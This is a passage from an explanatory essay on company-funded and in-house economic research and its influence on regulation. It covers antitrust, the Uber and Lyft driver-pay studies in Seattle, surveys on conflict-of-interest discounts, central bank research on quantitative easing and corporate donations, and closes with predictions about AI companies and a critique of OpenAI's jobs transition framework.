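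After the government won, Mehta restricted Google's exclusive contracts in September 2025 and ordered it to share some search data with rivals, but he rejected the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

### The decline in enforcement since the 1970s

The Google ruling was the government's first major monopolization victory in court since its case against Microsoft more than two decades earlier. Lancieri, Posner and Zingales (2022), in *The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement*, tried to explain why such cases had become rare. They used earlier counts of Justice Department cases, among other evidence, to show the change:

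| Justice Department antitrust cases per year | 1955–1979 | 1980–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 52 | 77 |
| Civil cases | 31 | 16 |
| Criminal cases | 21 | 61 |
| Cases against Fortune 500 companies | 21 | 6 |

The total rose because the department prosecuted more price-fixing, often by smaller firms. Over the same periods, cases about monopolization, exclusion of rivals and restrictions on distributors fell from at least 221 to 22. Enforcement shrank even more relative to the growing economy.

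A familiar explanation for the change in antitrust policy is that courts and agencies adopted better ideas. From the late 1960s, Chicago School economists and lawyers argued that much antitrust law protected inefficient firms at the expense of consumers. Courts and agencies cited this work and changed course. Lancieri and colleagues call this explanation the "enlightened technocratic narrative."

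Lancieri and colleagues traced who made the decisions that weakened antitrust enforcement. They found no sign in polls or presidential speeches that voters wanted weaker enforcement. Elected officials almost never passed laws or issued executive orders to restrict antitrust, and few of the judges and regulators they appointed expressed skepticism about it at their confirmation hearings. Those judges and regulators made nearly all the key changes once they were in office. Lancieri and colleagues concluded that academic ideas had little effect except where they suited big business, which promoted the Chicago School from the 1970s.

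By the 1980s and 1990s, newer economic work had largely displaced the Chicago view in universities, but the law barely moved. This is the best evidence Lancieri and colleagues offer against the explanation that judges simply followed the best current research, since judges who did so should have changed course again. Lancieri and colleagues also note that Stigler himself belonged to the Chicago School, and that his theory of regulation makes it odd to assume that antitrust was an exception.

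Lancieri and colleagues make a weaker case that business influence reduced antitrust enforcement than that public demand did not. They infer much of the influence from who gained, and companies can gain from a change they did not cause. Courts also move slowly because they follow precedent, which could explain why they kept older economic ideas after academics had dropped them. The Chicago School recommended the increase in price-fixing cases, although Lancieri and colleagues point out that almost nobody defends price-fixing. Scholars of the rival Harvard School had similar doubts about enforcement. One study they cite dates the fall in civil cases to 1972, which is early for either the new ideas or the business campaign to have had much effect.

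Eleanor Fox, an antitrust scholar who reviewed the paper for ProMarket, praised what it revealed about corporate capture but disputed its suggestion that judges and regulators had misled the Senate about their intentions. An appointee could sincerely promise to enforce the antitrust laws and also believe that most large mergers were harmless. Funded research could encourage that belief without anyone lying, but case counts and hearing transcripts can't show how often it did. The people involved also don't divide neatly into two camps. Carl Shapiro, one of the writers whom Lancieri and colleagues cite as treating public distrust of big business as populism, testified for the government against both AT&T and Qualcomm.

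## Ride-hailing: Uber's data and the economists who used it

In the Google search case, the law let the government demand the company's internal studies. Most cities had no such power over Uber when they had to decide how to regulate it in the mid-2010s. Uber's app matches passengers with drivers who use their own cars. The company treats the drivers as independent contractors and has maintained that minimum-wage laws therefore do not cover them. People disputed whether drivers earned a decent living, and only Uber and its smaller rival Lyft had the full trip and pay records.

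Uber is the closest precedent for the AI companies because it was a young company with a new service, whereas telephone and drug regulators had dealt with their industries for decades. Soumaya Keynes (2026), a Financial Times columnist, wrote that economists are flocking to AI labs as they once did to digital startups, partly for access to the companies' data. She thought the stakes were much higher this time because AI could reshape society, not just the taxi trade.

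### Research with Uber's records

Jonathan Hall, an economist at Uber, wrote an early and much-cited study of its drivers with Alan Krueger, a Princeton professor who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. Using company records and a survey of drivers, they found that Uber's drivers looked much like the overall workforce of their cities and that more than half drove 15 hours a week or less. This supported the company's account of driving as flexible extra income. They reported hourly earnings before expenses, so the study did not measure what drivers had left after paying for the car.

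In a 2016 paper, Peter Cohen and Hall, both of Uber, and three academics, including Steven Levitt of the University of Chicago, estimated riders' consumer surplus, the difference between what they would have paid and what they did pay. A passenger who would have paid $20 for a $12 trip, for example, gains $8. To measure this, the economists needed to know how many people would still ride at higher prices. Uber raises its fares when demand is high, and its software calculated the increase precisely but rounded it before showing it to the rider. Two riders in nearly identical conditions could therefore see different prices, almost as if by chance. By comparing how often such riders requested a ride, Cohen and colleagues estimated that UberX, the company's basic service, gave American consumers about $6.8 billion in surplus in 2015, or about $1.60 for each dollar they spent.

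The method is clever, and nobody could have used it without tens of millions of Uber's records. But the estimate covers only the benefit to riders, leaving out what drivers spent on their cars, what taxi drivers lost and the harm extra traffic did to everybody else. A city council would have to weigh all of these effects, and Uber had helped to produce a precise figure for the benefit to riders, the most favorable of them.

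Outsiders had worse evidence on drivers' pay. BuzzFeed News used leaked Uber documents to estimate that drivers earned an average of $8.77 an hour after expenses in Detroit, $10.75 in Houston and $13.17 in Denver (Bogage, *Here’s how much Uber drivers actually make per hour*). Uber responded with recalculations from other internal data.

### The Uber Files

In July 2022 the Guardian and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published stories from the Uber Files, a leak of more than 124,000 internal documents. *Uber paid academics six-figure sums for research to feed to the media* (Lawrence 2022) reported that Uber had paid prominent academics in Europe and the United States hundreds of thousands of dollars for reports it could use in lobbying. Uber approached university economists in France and Germany in 2014 and 2015, as the authorities there were cracking down on the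 company.

One French academic asked for a €100,000 consultancy fee. In 2016 the Financial Times cited the resulting report as evidence that Uber offered a "route out of the French banlieues," the poor suburbs of French cities, and Uber's executives were delighted. The money also bought Uber credibility, because a newspaper will print a professor's finding about jobs more readily than a company's claim.

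Krueger's fee was about $100,000, according to Axios' *$100K got Uber research published in prestigious outlet* (2022). The National Bureau of Economic Research, whose working papers most American economists read, published the paper. Lawrence called it part of "a production line of political ammunition." Krueger had died in 2019 and could not respond. The published paper did state that Hall worked for Uber and that Krueger had been its consultant while writing the first draft, so the leak mainly added the size of the fee and the paper's purpose. Krueger was an authority on the minimum wage, which made his name especially useful to a company accused of underpaying people.

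ProMarket (2022) drew attention to the other half of these deals, the promise of exclusive access to Uber's data. The exclusivity probably matters more than the fee, because other economists can check a paid study if they can get the same records, but here they could not.

### Two studies of Seattle drivers

In July 2020 two teams of economists published studies of drivers' pay in Seattle on the same day. The city had passed an ordinance in November 2019 that called for a minimum pay standard, and it hired James Parrott of the New School in New York and Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, to work one out. Uber and Lyft had asked Louis Hyman, an economic historian at Cornell, for the other study.

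Hyman's team put the median driver's pay at about $23.30 an hour after expenses. According to Fox Business' *Most Uber, Lyft drivers in Seattle not poorly paid*, only 8 percent of drivers earned less than the city's minimum wage of about $16. By contrast, Parrott and Reich (2020), in *A Minimum Compensation Standard for Seattle TNC Drivers*, put average pay at $9.73 after expenses and estimated that 84 percent of drivers fell short of the equivalent of the minimum wage. ("TNC" stands for transportation network company, the legal name for firms like Uber.)

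The Cornell team had the better data. They used Uber's and Lyft's records for about 14,000 drivers over a week in October 2019, and could see when a driver had both apps open. Parrott and Reich had a survey of more than 6,500 drivers, of whom 2,022 copied usable earnings for one week in December from their apps. Uber also gave the city weekly averages but no records for individual drivers, and Lyft gave no earnings data.

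The companies said they could not protect their data from Washington State's public records law, which might have exposed it to their competitors. SCC Insight's *The war heats up over Seattle’s attempts to regulate Uber and Lyft* (2020), an account on a local politics site, called this worry probably justified. Both companies had given New York City detailed records because the rules there protected the data. Still, the result suited the companies, since a Lyft spokeswoman could criticize the city's study for its limited data when the studies came out.

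SCC Insight dismissed the survey as practically worthless because full-time drivers were more likely to answer it. In the survey, 32 percent of drivers worked at least 32 hours a week, compared with 15 percent in the company records. That seriously distorts any description of who drives, but it affected the estimate of hourly pay much less. Average hourly pay before expenses was $21.53 in the survey and $23.23 in the figures Uber supplied. Parrott and Reich also found no consistent relationship between hours worked and hourly earnings. Better data would have changed their $9.73 estimate somewhat, but most of the gap between the teams' estimates came from what each chose to count.

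### Expenses and waiting time

Parrott and Reich charged drivers 72.5 cents for every mile. Their average driver covered about 16 miles per hour on the app, so the expenses came to $11.80 an hour:

| Expense | Cents per mile | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the car, or wear on a car already owned | 22.9 | 3.72 |
| Fuel | 9.4 | 1.53 |
| Car insurance | 7.0 | 1.14 |
| Maintenance | 6.5 | 1.06 |
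| Phone | 4.5 | 0.73 |
| Licenses and cleaning | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| Health insurance | 10.8 | 1.75 |
| Contractors' taxes | 9.5 | 1.54 |

Hyman's team at Cornell put drivers' expenses at 19 cents a mile, according to *Uber and Lyft claim Seattle rideshare drivers make $23.25 an hour after expenses*, a blog post by Gridwise, which makes an app for drivers. The two teams roughly agreed on fuel. But Hyman's team counted only about 2 cents a mile for the car itself, because it assumed that most drivers would own one anyway and so included only the marginal costs of the extra miles, such as gas and maintenance.

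Marginal cost is the right measure for deciding whether to drive on a free evening, but not for working out whether somebody can live on the job, because a person who bought a car to drive for Uber has to pay for the whole car. In the city's survey, 83 percent of full-time drivers who owned their cars had bought them at least partly for this work. Full-time drivers were a minority even in that survey, yet they provided 55 percent of the trips. Marginal cost therefore reflects the expenses of the typical driver better than those of the driver providing the typical trip.

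Consultants working with Uber's data have since accepted part of this argument. HR&A Advisors (2024) wrote that only marginal costs matter in most of the United States, but not in New York, where drivers commonly rent or buy a car for the job. If so, whether to count only marginal costs should depend on how many drivers in each city get a car for the job, and many in Seattle did.

Parrott and Reich also made a debatable choice. They subtracted the cost of health insurance from drivers' earnings, although they acknowledged that many drivers were not paying for any. Nearly two-thirds were uninsured or on Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. It is odd to subtract money that drivers never spent when estimating what they currently take home, though a city can reasonably decide that a fair wage should cover insurance. Without that deduction, the $9.73 becomes about $11.50.

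The other big disagreement was over time drivers spend waiting with the app on. Parrott and Reich counted all of it as work, while the Cornell team counted it only if a ride followed. Suppose a driver makes $60 in two and a half hours of rides and the waits before them, then waits another half hour, gets no request and goes home. The Cornell method gives $24 an hour, and Parrott and Reich's gives $20. The Cornell team said this choice added about $2.50 an hour to its estimate of the typical driver's pay. Lawrence Katz, a Harvard labor economist, objected in The New York Times' *When Scholars Collaborate With Tech Companies, How Reliable Are the Findings?* (2020) that a receptionist is at work even when nobody comes in. The case is less clear for drivers, because some of them study in the airport parking lot with the app on.

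At 16 miles an hour, the difference in expenses comes to about $8.70. With the $2.50 for waiting, it accounts for approximately four-fifths of the $13.57 gap. The share is not exact because the teams counted hours differently. Tips explain some of the remainder, since the Cornell figure included them and the city's did not.

Parrott and Reich later did a similar study for Minnesota with records of over 18 million trips. *Transportation Network Company Driver Earnings Analysis and Pay Standards* put median pay after expenses in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area at $13.63 an hour in 2022. Even with full trip records, their estimate was far from the Cornell figure, though pay in another state and year is not directly comparable.

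### How each side chose its economists

Uber and Lyft paid Cornell $120,000 for research costs such as assistants. Hyman and his fellow professors received no money, and he said the companies had not influenced his results. He acknowledged that his assumptions about waiting and expenses might have overstated pay somewhat, but said his team had also published results under other assumptions. He added that driving might be a worse deal for full-timers. Katz thought the expense figure was "way too low" but called the researchers "totally honest."

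Hyman says the companies approached him after people at Uber read his book *Temp*, a history of flexible work that was fairly positive about the online gig economy. Seattle chose its economists in much the same way, hiring Parrott and Reich after they had recommended a pay floor for New York. It hired them without competitive bids on a $53,000 contract, just under the $54,000 limit for doing so, and later added $33,000. They stated that they had no financial interest in the industry, but anyone who had read their New York report could have guessed the direction of the new one.

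### The pay standard

The council's 2019 ordinance had largely settled the dispute before either team reported. It defined a driver's services to include waiting for a request and listed depreciation and lease payments among the reasonable expenses. Parrott and Reich made the calculation the ordinance required, while the Cornell team addressed a different question.

Drivers have a passenger for only 49.2 percent of their time on the app and 62.2 percent of their miles. Parrott and Reich proposed to pay for the rest by raising the rates for the time and miles with a passenger:

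rate per minute = ($16.39 ÷ 60) ÷ 0.492 = $0.56

rate per mile = $0.725 ÷ 0.622 = $1.17

A typical trip of 12 minutes and 4 miles would then pay at least $11.40, compared with $8.25 at the time. The city would lower the rates for a company that kept its drivers busier, which would give companies a reason to cut idle time. SCC Insight objected that the easiest way to do that is to have fewer drivers. After New York adopted a similar formula, the companies limited how many people could drive, and some part-timers lost the freedom to work when they liked.

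On September 29, 2020, the council voted 9 to 0 for a minimum pay standard. The New York Times' *Seattle Passes Minimum Pay Rate for Uber and Lyft Drivers* (2020) reported that from January the companies would have to pay drivers roughly the equivalent of the city's $16 minimum wage for large employers, after expenses. The Cornell study did not prevent this. The city had its own economists and a law specifying what to count, and the Teamsters union backed the full-time drivers.

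Uber still commissions such studies. HR&A Advisors' *Rideshare Driver Earnings Benchmarking Study* (2025) covers Chicago, Philadelphia and Portland. The consultants said these cities were chosen partly to contribute to the regulatory debates in each.

### Which questions the data answer

Zingales told the Times that companies are unlikely to release data for a study they expect to make them look bad. His example was research on whether traffic deaths rise after Uber and Lyft arrive in a city, for which the companies supplied no detailed data.

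Victo Silva, Iryna Susha and two colleagues looked for this pattern in *The Epistemic Selectivity of Online Platforms*, published in *Platforms & Society*. They reviewed 397 empirical academic studies of 57 labor platforms operating in Europe and recorded where the data came from. In a summary for Harvard Kennedy School, Silva reported that only 7 percent, or about 28 studies, used data provided by the platforms. Those studies concentrated on topics such as consumer welfare and sustainability. Researchers who studied earnings, discrimination or working conditions mostly had to rely on interviews, surveys, fieldwork or data scraped from the platforms.

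About 28 papers is a small number, and a review of published work can't show which data requests the platforms refused. Trip records also measure riders' gains better than drivers' spending on their cars, so some of the tilt would exist even if companies shared everything. Uber has also supplied data for research on drivers, including a paper on the pay gap between men and women. But the most detailed data usually came through private agreements, often with elite institutions, and other researchers could rarely replicate the results.

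## What the record predicts for AI companies

In Seattle, Uber and Lyft had far better data than the city and still lost the council vote. Companies lost in other industries too, so the record does not support predicting that AI companies' economists will get their employers whatever rules they want.

| Industry | How the research reached officials | Who held the data | Opposing economists | Outcome |
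|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone service | Theories of monopoly, expert testimony and cost models | Telephone companies | Rivals' economists and, later, the regulator's own modelers | AT&T lost its local companies in 1982 but won looser price rules in 1989. Local companies lost on access charges in the US, while Telecom won in New Zealand. |
| US drug prices | An estimate of $2.6 billion per new drug and forecasts of lost drugs | Drug makers, which shared it in confidence | Academics using public filings, and the Congressional Budget Office | Drug makers lost the 2022 vote on Medicare negotiation, but the law spares new drugs and Congress has since weakened it. |
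| Drug purchasing in England | An economic model for each drug | Manufacturers, which must submit evidence to NICE | Academic review groups | Reviews raised the average cost estimate for cancer drugs by about 70 percent. NICE still recommended most drugs, some at a discount or for fewer patients. |
| US antitrust | Paid testimony and funded scholarship | Companies, though the government can demand internal records | The government's experts | AT&T and Qualcomm won. Google lost. |
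| Ride-hailing in Seattle | A study by academics the companies had approached | Uber and Lyft | Two economists hired by the city | The companies lost. |

The companies' clearest defeats were the American access charges, the Medicare law, the Google ruling and the Seattle pay standard. In each case, officials had evidence beyond what the losing company had prepared for them, such as the budget office's forecast or Google's internal estimates. AT&T's loss of its local companies is harder to interpret because AT&T settled before a verdict.

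The government's expert economist, Carl Shapiro, testified against both AT&T and Qualcomm, and both companies still won. The law often mattered more than the economists. In Seattle and for the American access charges, the law already specified what officials should measure, and in Qualcomm's case the appeals judges could rule without settling the economists' main dispute.

Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and these are unusual because each became a public fight that left records. Research that nobody opposed leaves few traces, so the table probably makes opposition look more common than it is. Studies with larger samples help with some of these problems.

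### How much readers discount a conflict of interest

*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized survey of leading academic economists, other academic economists and 1,500 American adults. Each respondent read nine short descriptions of findings, supposedly from a respected peer-reviewed journal, and rated how much they believed each one. They then learned of a possible conflict of interest, whose details varied at random, and said how it changed their view. On average, a conflict cut trust by 28 percent.

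In one description, about ride-hailing, a study's use of a company's private data lowered trust by 27 percent if the result favored the industry and by 13 percent if it did not. Public data raised trust by 4 percent. In another description, about a payments platform, trust fell by 52 percent, the largest drop in the survey, when the credit card company that supplied the data had a right of review. When the company had waived that right, trust rose by 12 percent.

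The size of a payment mattered less. An author's $10,000 consulting fee cut trust by 37 percent, and a $1 million fee cut it by 44 percent. Barrios and colleagues think this fits motivated reasoning better than the idea that researchers sell their results.

These figures understate how much less a conflicted paper is worth to readers, because readers already suspect some papers before they see a disclosure. Suppose a reader would give a clean paper a trust score of 100 and a conflicted one 61, and expects 39 percent of papers to be conflicted. The reader gives an unlabeled paper the weighted average, about 85. Learning of a conflict lowers that score to 61, a fall of 28 percent, although the conflicted paper is worth 39 percent less than a clean one. Barrios and colleagues also estimate this loss in value at 39 percent on average.

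The survey measured readers' suspicion, which may be too high or too low. Only 18 percent of the leading economists and 8 percent of the others answered, and they knew that the survey was about conflicts. Barrios and colleagues converted verbal answers into percentages, counting "somewhat" less trust as a 20 percent fall, for example. The ranking of conflicts is therefore more reliable than the exact numbers. Zingales, one of the team, had long argued that economists are open to capture, and by the survey's own estimate, readers trust a result 12 percent less when it agrees with an author's earlier work.

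Economists were more forgiving of conflicts of interest in their own specialty. When an author had been a paid expert for a company in a merger case, trust fell by 23 percent among economists who study industrial competition and by 39 percent among financial economists. For a study of a trading strategy, the financial economists were more lenient. Journals usually ask specialists to review papers, so reviewers may be the readers least troubled by a conflict.

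### Central banks' research on their own policy

Central banks offer a better test of in-house economists because they employ hundreds of them and publish their work. After the 2008 financial crisis, several central banks bought large quantities of bonds to support the economy, a policy called quantitative easing (QE), and their own economists estimated how well it worked. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compares 54 studies of the policy's effects in the United States, Britain and the euro area.

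The average study found that the policy had raised economic output by 1.57 percent at its peak. Papers written entirely by central bankers reported effects about 0.7 percentage points larger than papers by academics did, after adjusting for the country studied and the number and experience of the authors. All the central bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, while only half the academic papers did. Central bankers who reported larger effects also went on to better jobs. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with about half a promotion, such as moving halfway from economist to senior economist.

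Fabo and colleagues could not rule out that people who believe in quantitative easing are more likely to join a central bank. But the leaders of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had publicly criticized the policy, and their researchers found smaller effects on output than academics did. This evidence is statistically weak, though it suggests that researchers' results may lean toward their managers' views, whether those views favor a policy or oppose it.

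Fabo and colleagues surveyed the heads of research at 24 central banks. At most of the banks, managers helped choose research topics, usually by negotiating with the researcher, and reviewed papers before release.

Weale and Wieladek (2023) argued in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* that a few very high estimates had produced the gap in measured effects. The gap shrank to less than half its size when they used statistical methods that give extreme values less weight, and it was no longer significant in most versions of the analysis. The findings about careers and about the positive tone of central bank papers held up. Weale and Wieladek had both worked at the Bank of England, where Weale had helped set policy, and some of their papers were in the sample.

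Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues replied in a follow-up, also called *Fifty Shades of QE*, that the high estimates came from competent and often-cited papers. Central bankers including Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, both former heads of the US Federal Reserve, had mentioned some of those papers in speeches. The follow-up compared low, middling and high estimates separately and found a gap at every level. The gap was widest among the high estimates, but it was mostly not significant.

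Weale and Wieladek are right that the typical central bank paper may differ little from the typical academic one. But the reply matters more for the effect on policy, because officials quoted the high estimates.

### Donations and public comments

American agencies reading public comments on a proposed rule tend to trust a company's claims more if groups with different interests agree. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) tested whether those groups are as independent as they seem. It matched tax records of donations by companies' charitable foundations to 16,008 comments that 892 large companies filed between 2003 and 2016.

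A nonprofit that had received money from a company in the previous year was 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as that company. The comparison followed each pair of company and nonprofit over time, so a long-standing relationship can't explain the increase. The nonprofit's comment also resembled its donor's more closely than other comments on the rule did, especially in the year after a donation. When a recent recipient had commented, the agency's explanation of its final rule was closer to the company's wording. This shows the agency gave the company more attention, but not that the rule itself changed.

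The donations may have bought comments. Bertrand and colleagues describe a $1 million gift from Coca-Cola's foundation to an association of children's dentists, which had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay and later called the evidence "unclear." Companies may instead have funded groups that already agreed with them, which would be less troubling, but they would have had to pick each group just as its views on a particular issue came to match their own. Even if they did, an agency that did not know about the money would overestimate how many independent groups supported the companies.

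*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that only 6.3 percent of corporate charity was politically motivated, but that this was still 2.5 times what companies gave through their political action committees.

### Film critics and their owners' studios

A conflict of interest does not always produce bias. In *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, DellaVigna and Hermle (2017) checked whether critics at publications owned by the media companies News Corp and Time Warner favored their owners' films. News Corp owned both *The Wall Street Journal* and the film studio 20th Century Fox, and Time Warner owned *Time* magazine and Warner Bros.

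News Corp's critics seemed to favor Fox, the studio News Corp owned, because they rated its films higher than other studios' films. But some critics may simply like the kind of film Fox makes. DellaVigna and Hermle used individual viewers' ratings from online platforms to match Fox's films with similar ones, and found no bias at either News Corp or Time Warner. They could rule out a bias as small as one extra star, on a four-star scale, for every thirteen films.

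The study of film reviews offers three possible explanations for the lack of apparent bias: publications value their reputation, conglomerates may be organized in ways that protect critics, and a biased review may earn the owner very little. Reputation probably keeps critics honest because readers can watch the film and judge for themselves. Readers can't check an economic study based on private data that way. A rule that affects a whole industry is also worth far more to a company than one good review. Still, the study is a reason not to treat a raw gap between company and independent research as proof of bias.

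### Six predictions

The industry cases and these studies support six predictions that outsiders can check.

1. Any bias in AI companies' economic research will lie mainly in which topics they study and which results they release, and rarely in false numbers. None of the five industry cases turned on an invented figure, and economists who plan to return to a university have a reputation to protect. Outsiders who rerun a published analysis on the same data should therefore usually get the same answer. The companies' choice of topics should be less balanced than that of economists who work without company data. A company that regularly published research on workers who lost jobs to its own products would be evidence against this.

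2. Company research will have the most influence where only the company has the data. Governments measure employment and wages themselves, but they do not know what people ask chatbots to do. If the prediction is right, government reports will cite company figures far more often on how people use AI than on jobs. Influence of this kind can also last. Stucke and Bentley, writing in ProMarket, argue that later studies inherit the bias of an early paper based on private data, while their readers no longer see the original conflict. They give a parallel from law. In 1979, the Supreme Court took the idea that antitrust law exists to protect consumer welfare from a book by the legal scholar Robert Bork. More than 400 later decisions cited that standard, but only 16 cited the book.

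3. A regulator will move further from a company's estimate if it has its own model or hears from a rival with opposite interests. Researchers can test this by comparing the figure a company submits with the one an agency adopts, as they have done for NICE. An agency that has neither will probably adopt a figure close to the company's.

4. A few very high or very low estimates will account for much of the gap between company and independent research, and officials will quote those most. To check, someone would have to collect every estimate of one quantity, such as AI's effect on productivity growth, record who employed or paid the authors, and compare both averages and medians. The gap should be smaller in randomized trials, which leave researchers fewer choices. In medicine, Barrios and colleagues found that the difference between industry-sponsored and other studies was much smaller in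 trials than in observational research.

5. Groups that take AI companies' money will comment more often on the rules their donors care about, and in similar terms. The method Bertrand and colleagues used would show this, but only if the grants are public. American foundations must report every grant above $5,000, whereas researchers cannot trace money that a company gives directly.

6. Company research will matter more before a law passes than after, because a law can specify what officials must measure. With no federal law on frontier AI yet, the companies' economists are working at the stage when they can influence one most. If an eventual law relies on measures that only the companies can calculate, their research will stay influential for as long as the law lasts.

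### Interests that point both ways

In most of the earlier cases, it was easy to tell which answer suited the company. Drug makers wanted a high estimate of development costs, and Uber wanted a high estimate of drivers' pay. AI companies may gain from either exaggerating or playing down how much their products will disrupt work.

A finding that AI can replace many workers is evidence to customers and investors that the product is powerful. It may also persuade officials to adopt strict rules that large companies can afford to follow but small rivals can't. Stigler thought industries wanted this kind of control over entry from the state. But the same finding could lead to taxes on automation or laws that protect threatened jobs, so a company that fears those has a reason to report small effects.

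A finding that goes against a company's apparent interests is an unreliable sign of honesty, though readers commonly treat it as one. In the ride-hailing example, readers were only about half as suspicious of results that went against the industry. Readers who judged AI research the same way might trust a company's forecast of mass job losses because it looks like an admission, when it could equally be advertising.

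A better guess, based on the Bundesbank result, is that a company's economists will lean toward what its leaders already say in public. Leaders of AI companies disagree about how AI will affect jobs. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The next month Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said his company had no evidence of this. If a company's research contradicted its leaders, that would be a good sign of independence.

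Comparing company research with outside research will be harder than in the older industries because AI products change within months. If an outsider's result differs from a company's, the company may have been biased, or people may have started to use a newer model differently. A fair test has to use records from the same period.

The companies' disagreements could help regulators, as the dispute over telephone cost models did, but a company has little reason to attack a claim that also benefits it. All the AI companies gain from high estimates of what AI is worth to its users, and all have reasons to keep their usage data private. Drug makers were in the same position with estimates of the cost of developing a medicine, and the lower estimates had to come from outsiders.

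## OpenAI's economic research

OpenAI's researchers published research on jobs before the company had a chief economist. In March 2023 Tyna Eloundou, Pamela Mishkin and two co-authors estimated how much of the work in each American occupation a language model could speed up. They counted a task as exposed if a model, alone or with software built around it, could at least halve the time it took. By that measure, about 80 percent of workers had jobs in which models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks, and 19 percent had jobs in which they could affect at least half, as Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* recounts. Exposure doesn't predict who will lose a job, because an accountant who finishes in half the time may take on twice the work, or the firm may need fewer accountants.

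Ronnie Chatterji became OpenAI's first chief economist in 2024, on leave from Duke University. His biography on OpenAI's forum lists earlier posts as chief economist of the Commerce Department and senior economist at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. He reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, which relays reporting by WIRED. OpenAI's website files several of the team's reports under "Global Affairs."

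In an economic analysis released in July 2025, OpenAI (2025) credited ChatGPT with saving teachers nearly six hours a week and Pennsylvania state workers an average of 95 minutes a day on routine tasks. In a much more careful study that September, Chatterji, Tom Cunningham and five co-authors used software to sort messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans by topic and purpose. They found that 73 percent of use was unrelated to work, up from 53 percent a year earlier, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*. Chatterji presented the study as useful to elected officials and said most people were using ChatGPT at work to inform their decisions or look things up, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers* (2025).

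The team published far more in 2026, including a framework for sorting jobs (April), a version of it for the European Union (June), and a series on how people use ChatGPT at work (from July).

### The jobs transition framework

*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) tries to go beyond measuring exposure and come closer to a prediction. It sorts 921 occupations, which cover about 148 million American jobs, by three questions. The first is whether workers can use AI for a large share of an occupation's tasks. If they can't, the occupation goes into the group with less immediate change. If they can, the second question is whether lower costs would attract enough new business to keep everybody employed. If so, the job "grows with AI." If not, the third question is whether the work still needs a person. If it does, the job will "reorganize," perhaps with fewer workers. If it doesn't,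 the job is at high risk of automation.

A job can need a person because it is physical, because the law or a client requires someone to be accountable, or because the service depends on a human relationship. Court reporters are among the occupations most exposed to AI on some measures, but in most places a human must certify the transcript. Richmond did not count a general preference for dealing with people, so a customer service job does not qualify just because callers dislike talking to machines.

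The answer to the question about demand depends on price elasticity, which is how much more people buy when a price falls. Suppose an occupation's 100 workers produce 100 units, and AI cuts both the labor per unit and the price by 10 percent. With an elasticity of −0.5, sales rise 5 percent to 105 units, and employment falls to 94.5 workers. With an elasticity of −1.5, sales rise 15 percent to 115 units, and employment rises to 103.5 workers.

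Nobody has good estimates of this elasticity for 921 occupations, so Richmond used OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.4, to estimate them from job descriptions. Richmond also used the model to classify which jobs need a person, so two of the three criteria for sorting the jobs depend on OpenAI's product. Richmond admits that the elasticities are rough proxies that can't replace causal evidence, but also calls them largely consistent with published research. In one of Richmond's comparisons, a Wisconsin study found an elasticity of −0.72 for teachers, while the model's estimate was between −0.3 and −0.45, about half as large.

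| Group | Share of jobs | Task time exposed to AI | Task time "realized" in ChatGPT use | Unemployment, early 2024 | Unemployment, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Will reorganize | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 4.5% | 5.1% |

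Richmond treats the ChatGPT figures as confirmation of the framework because people use ChatGPT about three times as much for the tasks of high-risk jobs as for those of the least affected jobs. But usage is almost the same for the jobs predicted to grow as for the high-risk jobs. In all four groups, usage is between 22 and 31 percent of exposure. The usage data therefore mostly follow exposure, the measure the framework was meant to improve on, and can't distinguish the jobs that will shrink from the jobs that will grow. The report's appendix also lists observed use among the measures used to sort jobs into the groups. If it was used that way, it can't be an independent test of the framework.

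For the "realized" column, Richmond compared each task's share of work-related ChatGPT use with its share of the nation's working hours. If writing letters takes up 1 percent of working hours and 0.5 percent of the messages, it is half realized. The column does not show how much of their time people spend with ChatGPT, so it would not change if everybody used ChatGPT ten times as much for the same mix of tasks. Richmond also did not know who sent the messages, so a manager who asks ChatGPT to check a report adds to the figure for proofreaders, even if the company has just let its proofreader go.

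The unemployment data do not yet support the framework. Unemployment rose by the same 0.3 points in all three exposed groups and by twice as much in the group that AI should affect least. Richmond reported this openly and concluded that AI is still difficult to link to the overall labor market. The method assigns unemployed people to their last occupation, so it would probably miss some of the people most affected, such as graduates who have never had a job.

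Some details don't match. The report gives the number of jobs as both 153.7 million and 147.9 million, and a chart on OpenAI's website has 152 million. Richmond lists software developers among the occupations with the strongest demand response, which points toward growth. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), the summary most people will read, instead uses them as an example of jobs that will reorganize. The summary also says that ChatGPT use is three times as high in the riskiest jobs as in the whole workforce, but the report's figures imply a little under twice. These discrepancies look more like haste than bias, but Richmond left further details of the method and the robustness tests to a later technical appendix.

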